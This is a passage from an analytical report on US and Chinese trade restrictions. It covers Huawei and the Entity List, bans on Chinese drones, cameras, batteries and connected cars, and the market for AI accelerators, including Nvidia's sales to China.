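Research on innovation generally suggests that the controls encouraged Chinese firms to develop more technology of their own. Eitel describes a study of American controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019, which found that affected Chinese manufacturers produced more high-quality innovations. Crosignani and colleagues cite similar findings by Han, Jiang and Mei (2023), who attribute part of the response to government subsidies. The study Eitel describes ends before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Listed firms could still have advanced chips made abroad during that period, so the study is weak evidence of what happens when a company loses an input it can't replace.

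Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, studied the exchange of knowledge between the United States and China by tracking applications for foreign patents in about 39,000 fields of technology from 2015 to 2020. On average, the conflict between the two countries had no significant effect on applications, but they fell sharply in a limited number of fields. These tended to be fields that draw heavily on basic science and in which the United States was strong and China was already close behind. The estimates combine the effects of tariffs, investment rules and export controls, so they don't isolate the effect of the Entity List.

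These studies are compatible, since a firm can file more patents and find new suppliers while still making a worse product. Huawei has done some of each. It says it has designed and mass-produced 381 chip models in six years. In November 2026 it explained how its latest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, stacks circuits in layers to fit in more transistors. Huawei and a Chinese software company, Phlexing, developed the tool that checks such designs, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei's Patent Licensing Income Tops USD800 Million in 2025, VP Says* (2026). American companies dominate the market for chip design software, so the tool replaces another input that Washington can restrict. But Huawei still can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips.

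### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

The Entity List applies to the organisations it names, and for most of its history it did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS had listed that subsidiary too. A supplier could often sell to an unlisted subsidiary for the subsidiary's own use, but could not knowingly send goods through it to the listed parent. Huawei had many affiliates, and BIS was still adding them to the list in 2022, three years after it first listed Huawei.

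Chinese firms could also set up shell companies to buy restricted goods. Eitel points out that Entity List entries depend on addresses, so a chipmaker could move equipment from a listed factory to an unlisted one on the same site.

In September 2025 BIS tried to cover subsidiaries as a group with its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm that one or more of them owned by 50% or more in total. The rule would cover a subsidiary that was 60% owned by a listed company, but not one that was 40% owned. It would also cover a joint venture in which two listed companies each owned 25%.

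Under this rule, BIS would not have to find and name each subsidiary, but exporters would have to find out who owns their customers. A listed company could also avoid the rule by reducing its stake in a subsidiary to 49%. The rule would do little about shell companies whose owners hide their connection to a listed firm, since suppliers would either fail to discover the link or choose to ignore it.

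The rule had been in force for only about six weeks when the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce.

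China extended several of its own concessions at the same time. Besides keeping its controls on battery materials suspended, it extended the suspension of a ban on exporting dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, also for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The affiliates rule is still suspended in early December 2026, so an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can buy some American goods that its parent can't. The rule will apply again in January unless the two governments agree on another extension.

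Reinstating the rule might change American suppliers' behaviour less than its wording suggests, because many had already stopped selling to unlisted Chinese customers out of caution. It would matter more for suppliers that had kept selling to subsidiaries because the law allowed it.

### Was delay the aim?

Defenders of export controls argue that nobody expected them to destroy Huawei, and that the controls were meant to slow it down while American firms moved further ahead. After Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the controls were working because the phone's chip was "years behind what we have in the United States". Other defenders said that the chip was expensive to make and that SMIC might have used illegally obtained American technology.

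The processors in Huawei's phones show what the company could get at each point. TSMC made the 7-nanometre processor in a phone Huawei sold in 2018 and the 5-nanometre processor in one it sold in 2020. In 2023, three years after Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier, SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei had returned to the generation of manufacturing it had used five years earlier, while Apple was about to release a phone with a 3-nanometre chip. Because of the delay, Huawei lost most of its phone business for about three years.

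The gap may last into the next decade. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process with stacked designs by 2031, while TSMC said in 2025 that it planned to start making 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028. If both met these targets, Huawei would be about three years behind on density, and perhaps further behind on cost and power use. Huawei may also miss its target.

The evidence gives less support to the stronger claim that the controls would permanently weaken Huawei. Its revenue is close to its 2020 record, it leads the Chinese phone market again, and its share of the global network equipment market has hardly changed. Some of this might have happened without the controls, because the Chinese government was already subsidising a domestic chip industry before 2019. But until 2020 Huawei had little reason to buy from that industry, because TSMC offered better chips. The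 controls then sent one of the world's largest buyers of advanced chips to Chinese factories. SMIC gained large orders from a customer with few alternatives, and so more production experience.

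## Under what conditions did restrictions shift a market?

The Entity List crippled Huawei's phone business for about three years, although it did not restrict phone buyers. The other restrictions applied to customers, and their results ranged from ending Huawei's new 5G sales in Britain to barely changing the American drone market. The table compares five of these restrictions. It omits rules that are too new to have a result, such as the FCC's drone listing and the Pentagon's ban on six battery makers.

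| | British 5G order | US rural phone networks | Cameras under Section 889 | Drone bans before December 2025 | US car battery tariff and credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered demand | Nearly all 5G purchases | Carriers that take federal money | Agencies, contractors, grant money | Public agencies, a small part of the fleet | All imports; buyers who wanted the credit |
| Compliance | High, with a missed deadline | Under half of projects finished | High by brand name, otherwise unknown | Seemingly high where a ban applied | Partial, because leasing was a loophole |
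| Price gap to the best substitute | Unclear; rivals sell similar equipment | Carriers had chosen Huawei for its price | More than double | 8 to 14 times, on an old federal estimate | Up to 50% in production cost |
| Buyers | 35 operators | Many small carriers | Very many, mostly small | Hundreds of thousands, mostly individuals | A few large carmakers |
| Compensation | None | Up to $4.98 billion | None | Little | Credits for buyers and factories |
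| Tracing parts | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy for whole drones, hard for parts | Easy for cells, hard for materials |
| Aim 1: clear government systems | Not the aim | Not the aim | Largely met for branded cameras | Met in the armed forces, mixed in the states | Not the aim |
| Aim 2: cut the home-market share | No new 5G sales | No growth, slow removal | Sales fell by an unknown amount | DJI still dominant | Chinese share low and falling |
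| Aim 3: weaken the firm worldwide | No visible effect | No visible effect | Hikvision's revenue rose | DJI still the largest maker | Chinese share rose |
| Aim 4: build a replacement | Nokia and Ericsson gained | Established foreign suppliers gained | Some rivals gained | Skydio grew, outside the consumer market | New plants, dependent on credits |

Some entries are judgements, especially on compliance, since nobody counts relabelled cameras or Chinese parts inside other products. No restriction on buyers visibly weakened a supplier worldwide, mainly because each supplier could still sell in China. Results within the restricting country vary much more. These differences might depend on whether the rule reached private buyers, whether acceptable substitutes existed, whether someone paid for the switch, and whether the government acted before the supplier was entrenched.

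### Private buyers and substitutes

Britain's order applied to the phone companies, and the battery tariff applied to every importer. The drone bans applied only to public agencies, and private owners kept flying DJI drones.

How much a ban influences private buyers it doesn't cover seems to depend on how much they need the government. Large camera installers had government business to protect and dropped Hikvision cameras before any law required it, and Duke Energy did the same with CATL batteries. Hobbyists and farmers had no such business and kept buying DJI drones.

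Legal authority over buyers was not enough by itself to displace the supplier. A rule required the rural carriers to remove equipment, and they had money to do it, but most missed their deadline. The FCC's 2022 camera order applied to every buyer but only to new models, so older ones stayed on sale.

Wherever a supplier lost market share quickly, an established rival was ready to replace it. British operators turned to Nokia and Ericsson, and American carmakers already bought from Panasonic and the Korean firms. Substitutes also help explain the collapse of Huawei's phone sales. Customers who couldn't get a Huawei phone could buy another brand, so rivals gained those sales within months.

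American drone buyers had much less choice. The Oregon Department of Aviation's *Impacts of Federal Restrictions on State UAS Programs* (2026), the survey of 25 states behind the count of 467 affected drones, reports that in Idaho, for example, the cost of a replacement rose from about $15,000 in May 2025 to more than $42,000. Georgia reported that the rules affected about 80% of its fleet, but agencies in Texas and South Carolina reported no effect, because they already flew compliant drones. Compliant drones can apparently do some public work for an agency willing to pay for them. The survey doesn't show whether the Texas and South Carolina agencies do the laser mapping that other states found hardest to replace.

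### Money and notice

British operators have mostly complied with the government's order without compensation, while American rural carriers fell behind despite receiving billions of dollars. Compensation therefore can't determine whether a compulsory rule works, although small carriers could hardly have started complying without it.

Paying buyers to switch suppliers matters more when they are free to refuse. The American electric car tax credit rewarded buyers for avoiding Chinese battery cells, and Korean battery suppliers' North American business shrank sharply when the credit ended.

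Advance notice can partly substitute for replacement funding. Suppose an agency owns 40 drones that cost $5,000 each and last four years, with ages spread evenly. An immediate ban wastes half of their useful life on average, a loss of $100,000. If the agency may keep flying them for four years, its only added cost is the higher price of the new drones. Arkansas allowed four years and provided no replacement money, according to Flying's *Arkansas the Latest State to Implement DJI Drone Ban*. Florida grounded its drones first and found money later. DroneXL (2025), which is critical of the ban, valued the grounded equipment at $200 million, eight times the state's replacement fund, and reported a cap of $25,000 for each new drone.

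Congress passed the American Security Drone Act in December 2023, which gave federal grant recipients two years' warning of the ban on using federal funds. But the White House budget office issued its instructions only on 21 November 2025, a month before the ban took effect (DroneXL, 2026). British operators, by comparison, had more than seven years' warning.

### Connected cars: a rule that came first

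Huawei lost its new sales in Britain even though it was well established there, so early action isn't essential, but it does seem to be cheaper. The biggest American phone companies never had much Huawei equipment to remove, and American carmakers never depended on Chinese battery cells. The clearest deliberate attempt to act early concerns cars that communicate by mobile, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite signals, as new cars generally do.

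BIS asked for comments in March 2024, proposed a rule that September and published the final version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the following January. The rule covers two systems. One is the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world, and the other is the software that drives a car without human input. It contains three prohibitions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* summarises:

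| What the rule prohibits | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Firms under Chinese or Russian control selling connected cars in the United States, even cars without Chinese or Russian technology | Model year 2027 |
| Anyone importing or selling a car that contains Chinese or Russian communication or self-driving software | Model year 2027 |
| Anyone importing Chinese or Russian communication hardware for cars | Model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year |

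The rule applies equally to private and public sales. It exempts cars already on the road and vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. It also exempts software components that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no firm under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them after that date. Importers and manufacturers must declare every year that they comply.

Industry considerably influenced the final text. BIS first considered six systems, including driver assistance and battery management, and dropped most of them after companies asked for a narrower rule. It left out lidar, although it agreed that Chinese lidar posed a risk, and dropped a demand for full inventories of parts and code. *BIS makes flurry of changes to Chinese, Russian connected vehicle ban* (Fortnam, 2025) reported that BIS had moved commercial vehicles to a separate rule and given firms more time on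 some points. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had pressed for revisions, noted the narrower scope in *Biden Administration Bans "Nearly All" Chinese Vehicles*. One commenter called the threats hypothetical. BIS conceded that many of the risks were "forward-looking" and said it wanted to act before China or Russia could exploit them.

The rule has been hardest on the few companies that already sold cars made in China. *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (AsiaOne, June 2026) described Ford and others rushing to get permission to continue. Ford's Lincoln Nautilus needs approval because Ford installs its software in China, even though it writes the software in America. *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media article relaying Reuters, reported that Ford was likely to start importing the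 2027 model in January and found the licensing process opaque.

Congress is considering a stricter version. On 2 December 2026, four legislators announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would also cover Iran and North Korea and would ban production and resale as well as imports and sales, according to Vimal's *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (2026). The ban on vehicles and software would start in 2027 and the hardware rules in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). The prohibitions would last until at least 2042, and the Commerce Department could extend them five years at a time, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* on InsideEVs. The House plans to vote in the week of 7 December under a procedure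 requiring a two-thirds majority. Neither chamber has passed the bill yet, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026), and President Trump, who would have to sign it, has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America.

Unions and parts suppliers support the bill, while carmakers have welcomed it but want a say in the details, according to *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (IANS, 2026). Ownership has been the difficult point, and an earlier draft set thresholds that could have caught carmakers based outside China, according to *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026). *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the bill needed substantial changes. The existing rule has already led to different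 outcomes for two brands linked to the Chinese group Geely. The government has let Volvo, which Geely controls, go on selling cars but refused Polestar, according to InsideEVs.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, argued for acting quickly: "We cannot afford to wait until Chinese-made cars are here". He pointed to Europe, where Chinese brands' share of new car sales rose from 10.7% in the second quarter to 14.6% in September 2026.

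The cost estimates support him to some extent. BIS expects the rule to affect 27 to 215 companies. Each would spend $57,000–77,000 on understanding the rule and checking suppliers, and then up to $48,000 a year. The total would be at most about $17 million at the start and $10 million a year afterwards, compared with roughly $5 billion for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from small American phone networks. This comparison understates the cost of the car rule, because BIS's figures cover paperwork and checking but not the cost of switching to new suppliers.

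It is much harder to show that the rule kept Chinese cars out. Very high tariffs had made them nearly impossible to sell in America before the first prohibition began. Chinese cars are popular in Mexico and have started to sell in Canada. Without any restrictions, a Chinese brand would probably be trying to sell in the United States too, but the tariffs alone might have stopped it.

### What five cases can prove

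With four explanations, each either present or absent, sixteen combinations are possible. The five cases fill five of them:

| Case | Reached private buyers | Substitute existed | Someone paid | Supplier not yet entrenched | Supplier lost ground or stayed small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British 5G order | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US rural networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Cameras, Section 889 | No | Yes, at a price | No | No | Partly |
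| Drones before December 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| US car batteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing drones with car batteries doesn't help us choose among the explanations, because the drone bans had none of the four advantages and the battery rules had all of them. Britain's order and the camera ban are a better comparison. Both faced an entrenched supplier and neither came with compensation, so the British order's wider reach is the most likely reason it had more effect. But the British order was also easier to enforce, because it covered only 35 operators and equipment that is hard to disguise, while cameras have far more buyers and are sold under dozens of brand names.

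These advantages tend to occur together. An industry with a few large, licensed buyers is easy to regulate and inspect, and it attracts rival suppliers. Governments also choose strict rules where they expect them to work. BIS gave carmakers three more model years to replace Chinese hardware than to replace software, and Congress postponed the Pentagon's battery rules until 2027 and later. If governments are stricter where substitutes exist, strict rules will look effective partly because of the substitutes. The choice of cases may also mislead, because a market that a Chinese firm dominates despite a ban attracts more attention than one that a supplier left quietly.

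Neighbouring American states allow a cleaner comparison. Florida grounded its agencies' DJI drones in 2023. The federal rules of December 2025 affected 75% of Alabama's surveyed fleet and about 80% of Georgia's, so agencies there had evidently kept using Chinese drones in the meantime. The three states had the same shops, prices and federal rules, and differed mainly in Florida's ban. Researchers could use FAA registrations to compare DJI's share of newly registered private drones in each state before and after the ban. If, for example, the share fell from 90% to 84% in Florida and to 87% in the other two, the extra three percentage points would be a fair estimate of the ban's effect on private buyers, whom it didn't cover.

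The comparison is limited because registrations miss the lightest drones and the Remote ID measurements began too late to show what Florida looked like before its restrictions. The federal restrictions affected every state from December 2025, so the useful period is less than three years. A study could include more states, however, since the Foundation for American Innovation counted seven with some restriction on Chinese drones before Congress passed the American Security Drone Act.

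Two other comparisons could help isolate what shifts a market. Sweden and Germany had the same 5G suppliers to choose from, but only Sweden ordered early removal, so a lack of substitutes can't explain a difference in Huawei's share between them. In the American car battery market, the buyers' credit ended in September 2025 while the tariff stayed. If Chinese makers' share remains near 5% after carmakers' existing supply contracts run out, the credit's sourcing conditions probably didn't keep it low.

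### Three replies in defence of the bans

Section 889's purchasing rule was never meant to move the market, and it mostly did what it promised. Defenders often say the same of the bans in general, but this is less convincing for the later measures, since the FCC justified its June 2026 prohibition by the risk from the equipment no matter who uses it. Even a ban aimed only at government purchasing works less well when the wider market stays the same. Many state transport departments now choose which drones to fly based on who funds the project. New York restricts 23 of its 25 drones on federal projects, and Minnesota, where 84% of the aircraft are foreign-made, also separates the work by funding. A department that does this can survey one bridge with a DJI drone and then have to find another aircraft for the next. California stopped flying DJI and Autel drones, which made up less than a third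 of its fleet, on all its projects.

A second defence is that the bans need more time. This is convincing for a rule that stops all new sales, such as the FCC's drone listing, which should have several years before anyone judges it by the drones in use. More time doesn't help a rule that covers few buyers. In the earlier camera example, the leading maker keeps 76% of sales however long the federal ban lasts, even if it is fully obeyed. DJI still dominated eight years after the Army's 2017 order. A fair test is the supplier's share of new sales, which should fall within a year or two if the rule is working at all.

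The best of the three replies is that the bans created demand that new suppliers now depend on. Skydio might not have survived on sales to hobbyists. Idaho's experience with prices fits the first stage of the theory that Evenett and Hoekman describe, but the later fall in prices that the theory predicts hasn't visibly happened with drones. Early chipmakers went on to win private customers, whereas Skydio left the consumer market and the Korean battery makers struggled as soon as one of their subsidies ended. A firm that depends on protected orders is good enough if the aim is a trusted supplier for the armed forces, but there is little evidence so far that bans can produce a competitor to DJI or CATL.

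### Costs to users and gains in security

The costs are easier to count than the gains, but they are still uncertain. The Oregon Department of Aviation estimated that replacing state transport agencies' drones nationwide would cost $15–210 million, including training and software. It reached its top figure of about $2 billion by assuming that local agencies and contractors have up to eight times as many affected drones as the states. An alternative calculation in the same paper, based on the number of counties, towns and transit agencies, gives a total of $40–330 million. Percentages can also mislead, since Wisconsin lost its whole fleet but accounts for only one of the 467 drones in the total.

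Restrictions can cost states more than the price of new drones. States use drones to check landslides, floods and damaged bridges without sending people into danger. They often start an emergency response with their own money and claim it back from the federal government later, so a crew that flies a DJI drone in the first hours may put the claim at risk. Alaska, which has some of the most remote U.S. roads, had to restrict 65 of its 130 drones. It estimated the loss at $1.8 million and the cost of replacing them at $3.9 million.

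The security gain from a ban depends on the kind of harm. Some harm is concentrated in a few places, such as a camera inside a military office or a drone filming a weapons site, and a narrow ban can remove most of that risk at modest cost by covering those places. Other harm, such as Beijing cutting off support for every DJI drone at once, grows with the amount of equipment in use. Removing police and fire department drones, a small part of the fleet, would leave most of that exposure in place.

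Replacing state transport departments' drones would cost $56 million, by the survey's middle estimate. If a serious leak through those drones would cost the country $2 billion, the ban is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of such a leak by at least 2.8 percentage points. That seems a lot to expect where drones photograph bridges and road works, many of which anyone can see, but more plausible where they work around ports or military bases. Grounding drones by location instead of by source of funds would probably provide more security for the same money.

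The car rule, by contrast, costs the government and the industry little because there are few Chinese cars to remove, and it addresses a harm that would grow with every car sold. It mainly hurts drivers, who could lose access to some of the cheapest electric cars in the world until 2042.

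## What do the cases imply for AI accelerators?

In AI accelerators, the usual roles are reversed. China's government is trying to replace Nvidia, the dominant supplier, an American company whose chips train and run most of the world's large AI models. The US government has also been restricting Nvidia's sales to China, so China's rules can't be the only cause of the fall in Nvidia's Chinese business.

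### Pressure from Beijing and Washington

The United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has tightened the limits several times. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied. In April 2025 Washington extended its licence requirement to one of these, the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unwanted stock and orders, according to its annual report. In August 2025 the US government licensed some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers, but Nvidia sold only about $60 million of chips under those licences.

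On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Over the next few weeks, officials asked technology companies to justify their H20 orders and urged them to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Beijing published no ban. Like the American commerce secretary's call to Sprint about Huawei in 2010, these warnings worked because the companies depended on the government for other things.

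A more formal rule followed in November 2025, according to press reports. New data centres that received any state money had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. This is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the American grant rule on cameras, but it goes further, because a data centre that took some state money apparently could not buy Nvidia chips even with its other funds.

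Washington then eased its restrictions. After a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually in January 2026 and approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The chips had to pass through the United States for inspection, which made them subject to a 25% import tariff that Nvidia paid because it could not pass the cost on to customers.

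Few of the chips reached mainland China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived in the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne (2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but didn't explain why or say whether the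 halt was permanent.

### What Nvidia's accounts show

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual accounts, sorts revenue by where the direct customer has its headquarters. The last row of this table adds the half-year figures from Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026:

| Period | Revenue from customers based in China or Hong Kong ($ billion) | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
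| Year to January 2024 | 12.3 | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | 25.0 | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | 19.7 | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | 12.4 | 7% |

The share fell by almost two-thirds, but the dollar amount fell much less, because Nvidia's sales everywhere else grew so fast.

Sales of AI chips to data centres in China fell much further. Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of its Hopper-generation data-centre products, which include the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter to April 2025. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that the company's data-centre chip sales to China were "essentially nil" in the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia shipped no Hopper products to China in the quarter to April 2026.

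Chinese companies nevertheless spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia in the quarter to July 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Hopper shipments to China were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter, or under $0.9 billion, so some $7 billion went on other things. Some of that was probably graphics cards for games and workstations. Some may have been newer AI chips that Chinese companies installed in other countries, since Nvidia warns in its filing that the place of shipment can differ from the customer's headquarters. Nvidia doesn't report the split.

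In the quarter to October 2026 Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. That figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, they would have cost $4,000 each, but H200s sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the chips were unsold or recorded elsewhere in the accounts, or the stockpile was smaller than Reuters' two sources believed.

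Losing most of the large Chinese market has not visibly weakened Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year, and it told investors that it was short of supply, so capacity freed by the loss of Chinese orders could serve other customers. This resembles the Baldwin–Richardson result for government purchases, except that the lost buyer is a whole country instead of a government.

### Which government stopped the sales?

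Nvidia's sales to China can't exceed the smallest of three quantities: what Washington licenses, what Beijing lets in, and what Chinese companies want to buy.

Beijing limited sales of the H200 to China in 2026 more tightly than Washington did. If the ten approved companies had allowances of 100,000 chips each, Washington would have allowed up to a million. Demand was large enough for hundreds of thousands of chips to pile up in Hong Kong. Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that it could not sell all the chips it had licences for. Nvidia had lobbied Washington for those licences, so it had an interest in showing that the remaining obstacle was not in Washington, but Kessler's testimony and the reports from Hong Kong support its account.

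Chinese companies had been buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's H20 chips, but stopped in the spring of 2025 because Washington required a licence that Nvidia didn't have. The $60 million in sales after August 2025 is harder to interpret, because the US licences covered only some products and customers, and Chinese officials were telling those customers not to buy.

Washington still doesn't license Nvidia's newer chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, for sale to China. Beijing's view of them has therefore had no effect on sales, and nobody can tell from the accounts whether Beijing would let them in.

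When two governments limit the same sales, the effects of their limits can't simply be added together. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 chips, Washington licenses 40 and Beijing admits 10, so 10 are sold. Removing only Washington's limit would change nothing, and removing only Beijing's would add 30 sales, but removing both would add 90. Most of the lost sales return only if both governments lift their limits, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed percentage of the loss to each.

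The American controls also made the Chinese rules easier to impose. Because Nvidia could offer China only a weakened chip in 2025, buyers lost less by switching to Huawei than they would have if Nvidia's best chips had been available. The controls also gave Chinese companies their own reason to look for another supplier, since Washington had already stopped their deliveries once without much warning.

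### How much China's own makers can supply

The leading Chinese accelerator is Huawei's Ascend. Alibaba and Baidu also have chip units, and Cambricon is an independent designer. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied slightly more than half of the roughly four million accelerator cards that went into the Chinese market in 2025. IDC put the Chinese makers' share at around 40%, with Huawei accounting for about half of that.

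IDC's estimate is a count of cards, so a small card that runs finished models counts the same as a large chip that trains new ones. It is also hard to reconcile with accounts showing almost no data-centre chip sales to China after the spring of 2025, unless server makers were installing chips they had bought earlier. By August 2026 James was reporting that domestic chips had cornered the market, as one would expect once those stocks ran down.

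Estimates of output differ even more than estimates of market share. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. IDC's estimate, which covers cards that reached customers, implies about four times as many. Part of the gap may come from how chips are counted, because one of Huawei's main products, the Ascend 910C, joins two processors in one package. Another part comes from stock, because Huawei had obtained a large number of processors from TSMC through another Chinese company before TSMC stopped the orders in 2024.

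When chips are this scarce, the domestic share is a poor measure of what a ban has achieved. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power in a year, domestic makers can produce 40, and Nvidia would supply the other 60. A complete ban on Nvidia raises the domestic share from 40% to 100% without increasing Chinese production, and leaves buyers with 40% of what they wanted. China's case-by-case import licences seem intended to manage this trade-off by admitting enough foreign chips to keep the big internet companies working, but not enough to take orders from Huawei.

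The domestic makers do gain the assurance that customers will be there when new factories open, though this benefit doesn't show in the first year. China's battery subsidies once gave CATL and BYD the same assurance, but battery makers could use extra money to raise output by buying more machines and materials, which an Ascend factory can't always do.

### What holds buyers in place

Nvidia's customers have several reasons to stay, and only one of them is the chip itself.

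CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, released in 2007. Most researchers use it only indirectly, through frameworks such as PyTorch, which pass the heavy calculations to libraries that Nvidia has spent years tuning to its own hardware. To move a model to a different chip, engineers have to connect the framework to the new maker's libraries, rewrite any custom routines their team wrote for speed, and check that the model still gives the same results and runs fast enough to justify the switch. Nvidia has also built software packages on CUDA for particular industries, such as healthcare and self-driving cars.

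These costs are mostly fixed, so they weigh much more on small customers than on large ones. Suppose moving to another chip costs $40 million in engineers' time. For a company buying 500 chips at $25,000 each, that is more than three times the price of the chips. For a company buying 100,000 chips, it is 1.6% of the price.

The American market supports this. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and Amazon built a data centre in Indiana that uses its chips to serve the AI company Anthropic. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by an American research group. Nobody banned Nvidia from these data centres. The customers were large enough to pay for an alternative, and they wanted one because Nvidia's chips were scarce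 and its prices were high. Nvidia reports that three-quarters of its revenue is gross profit.

Connections between chips also keep buyers with one maker. Companies train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. Nvidia sells the links as well as the chips, and one Blackwell system joins 72 processors so tightly that they work almost as one. Huawei's competing system compensates for weaker chips by joining 384 of them, but it uses far more electricity. A customer usually can't replace one chip in such a system with a rival's, but it can choose a different maker for its next data centre. A large AI company may get that chance every year, compared with once a decade for the school in the earlier camera example.

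In China the harder constraint is manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors now that TSMC won't, still lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make almost all of it, and in December 2024 Washington restricted its export to China. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, limited AI chip output worldwide in 2025, rather than the supply of processors.

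An established buyer can also reserve scarce supply years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to buy supply and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026. A newcomer in any country without that much money has to wait behind it.

### Why the installed base matters less

Telephone operators take years to remove a supplier because most of their equipment is old, whereas most AI accelerators in use are new. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

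At that rate, if the latest year's sales are 100 units, the year before had 40, the one before that 16, then 6.4, and so on. The whole series adds up to about 167, so the latest year makes up 60% of everything ever sold. In general, when sales grow by a factor *g* each year:

*latest year's part of all sales = 1 − 1/g*

With *g* at 2.5, the result is 0.6. The true figure is probably a little higher. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the oldest years contribute even less than the formula assumes. Epoch AI separately found that the total computing capacity of all AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which puts the latest year's share at about 62%. These are shares of computing power, and the latest year's share of the number of chips is smaller because new chips are more powerful than old ones.

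A ban on new sales can therefore change what is in use much faster than in telephone networks. Suppose a supplier starts with 80% of the equipment in use and sells nothing more, while rivals fill the whole gap. The radio network column assumes the eight-year life used earlier and no growth:

| Years after the ban | Supplier's share of AI computing power | Supplier's share of radio network equipment |
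|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 32% | 70% |
| 2 | 13% | 60% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |

The figures in the accelerator column depend heavily on how much rivals can supply in place of the banned company. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, 80 of them from the banned supplier, and would normally add 150 over the next year, but the permitted makers can supply only 50. The banned supplier's share then falls to 53%, and the country ends the year with 150 units instead of 250. Delaying purchases also does more harm with accelerators than with drones. A police department that postpones buying drones for a year still has roughly the fleet it needs, but a company that buys no accelerators for a year ends up with 40% of the computing power of competitors that started level with it and followed the world trend.

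Fast growth also makes a ban's results easy to undo. If China replaced every Nvidia chip and then allowed free imports for a year, Nvidia could supply up to 60% of the country's computing power by the end of that year, provided it had enough chips and Washington allowed the sales. Huawei's radio equipment could not return to British networks nearly that quickly.

### Restrictions on Ascend chips abroad

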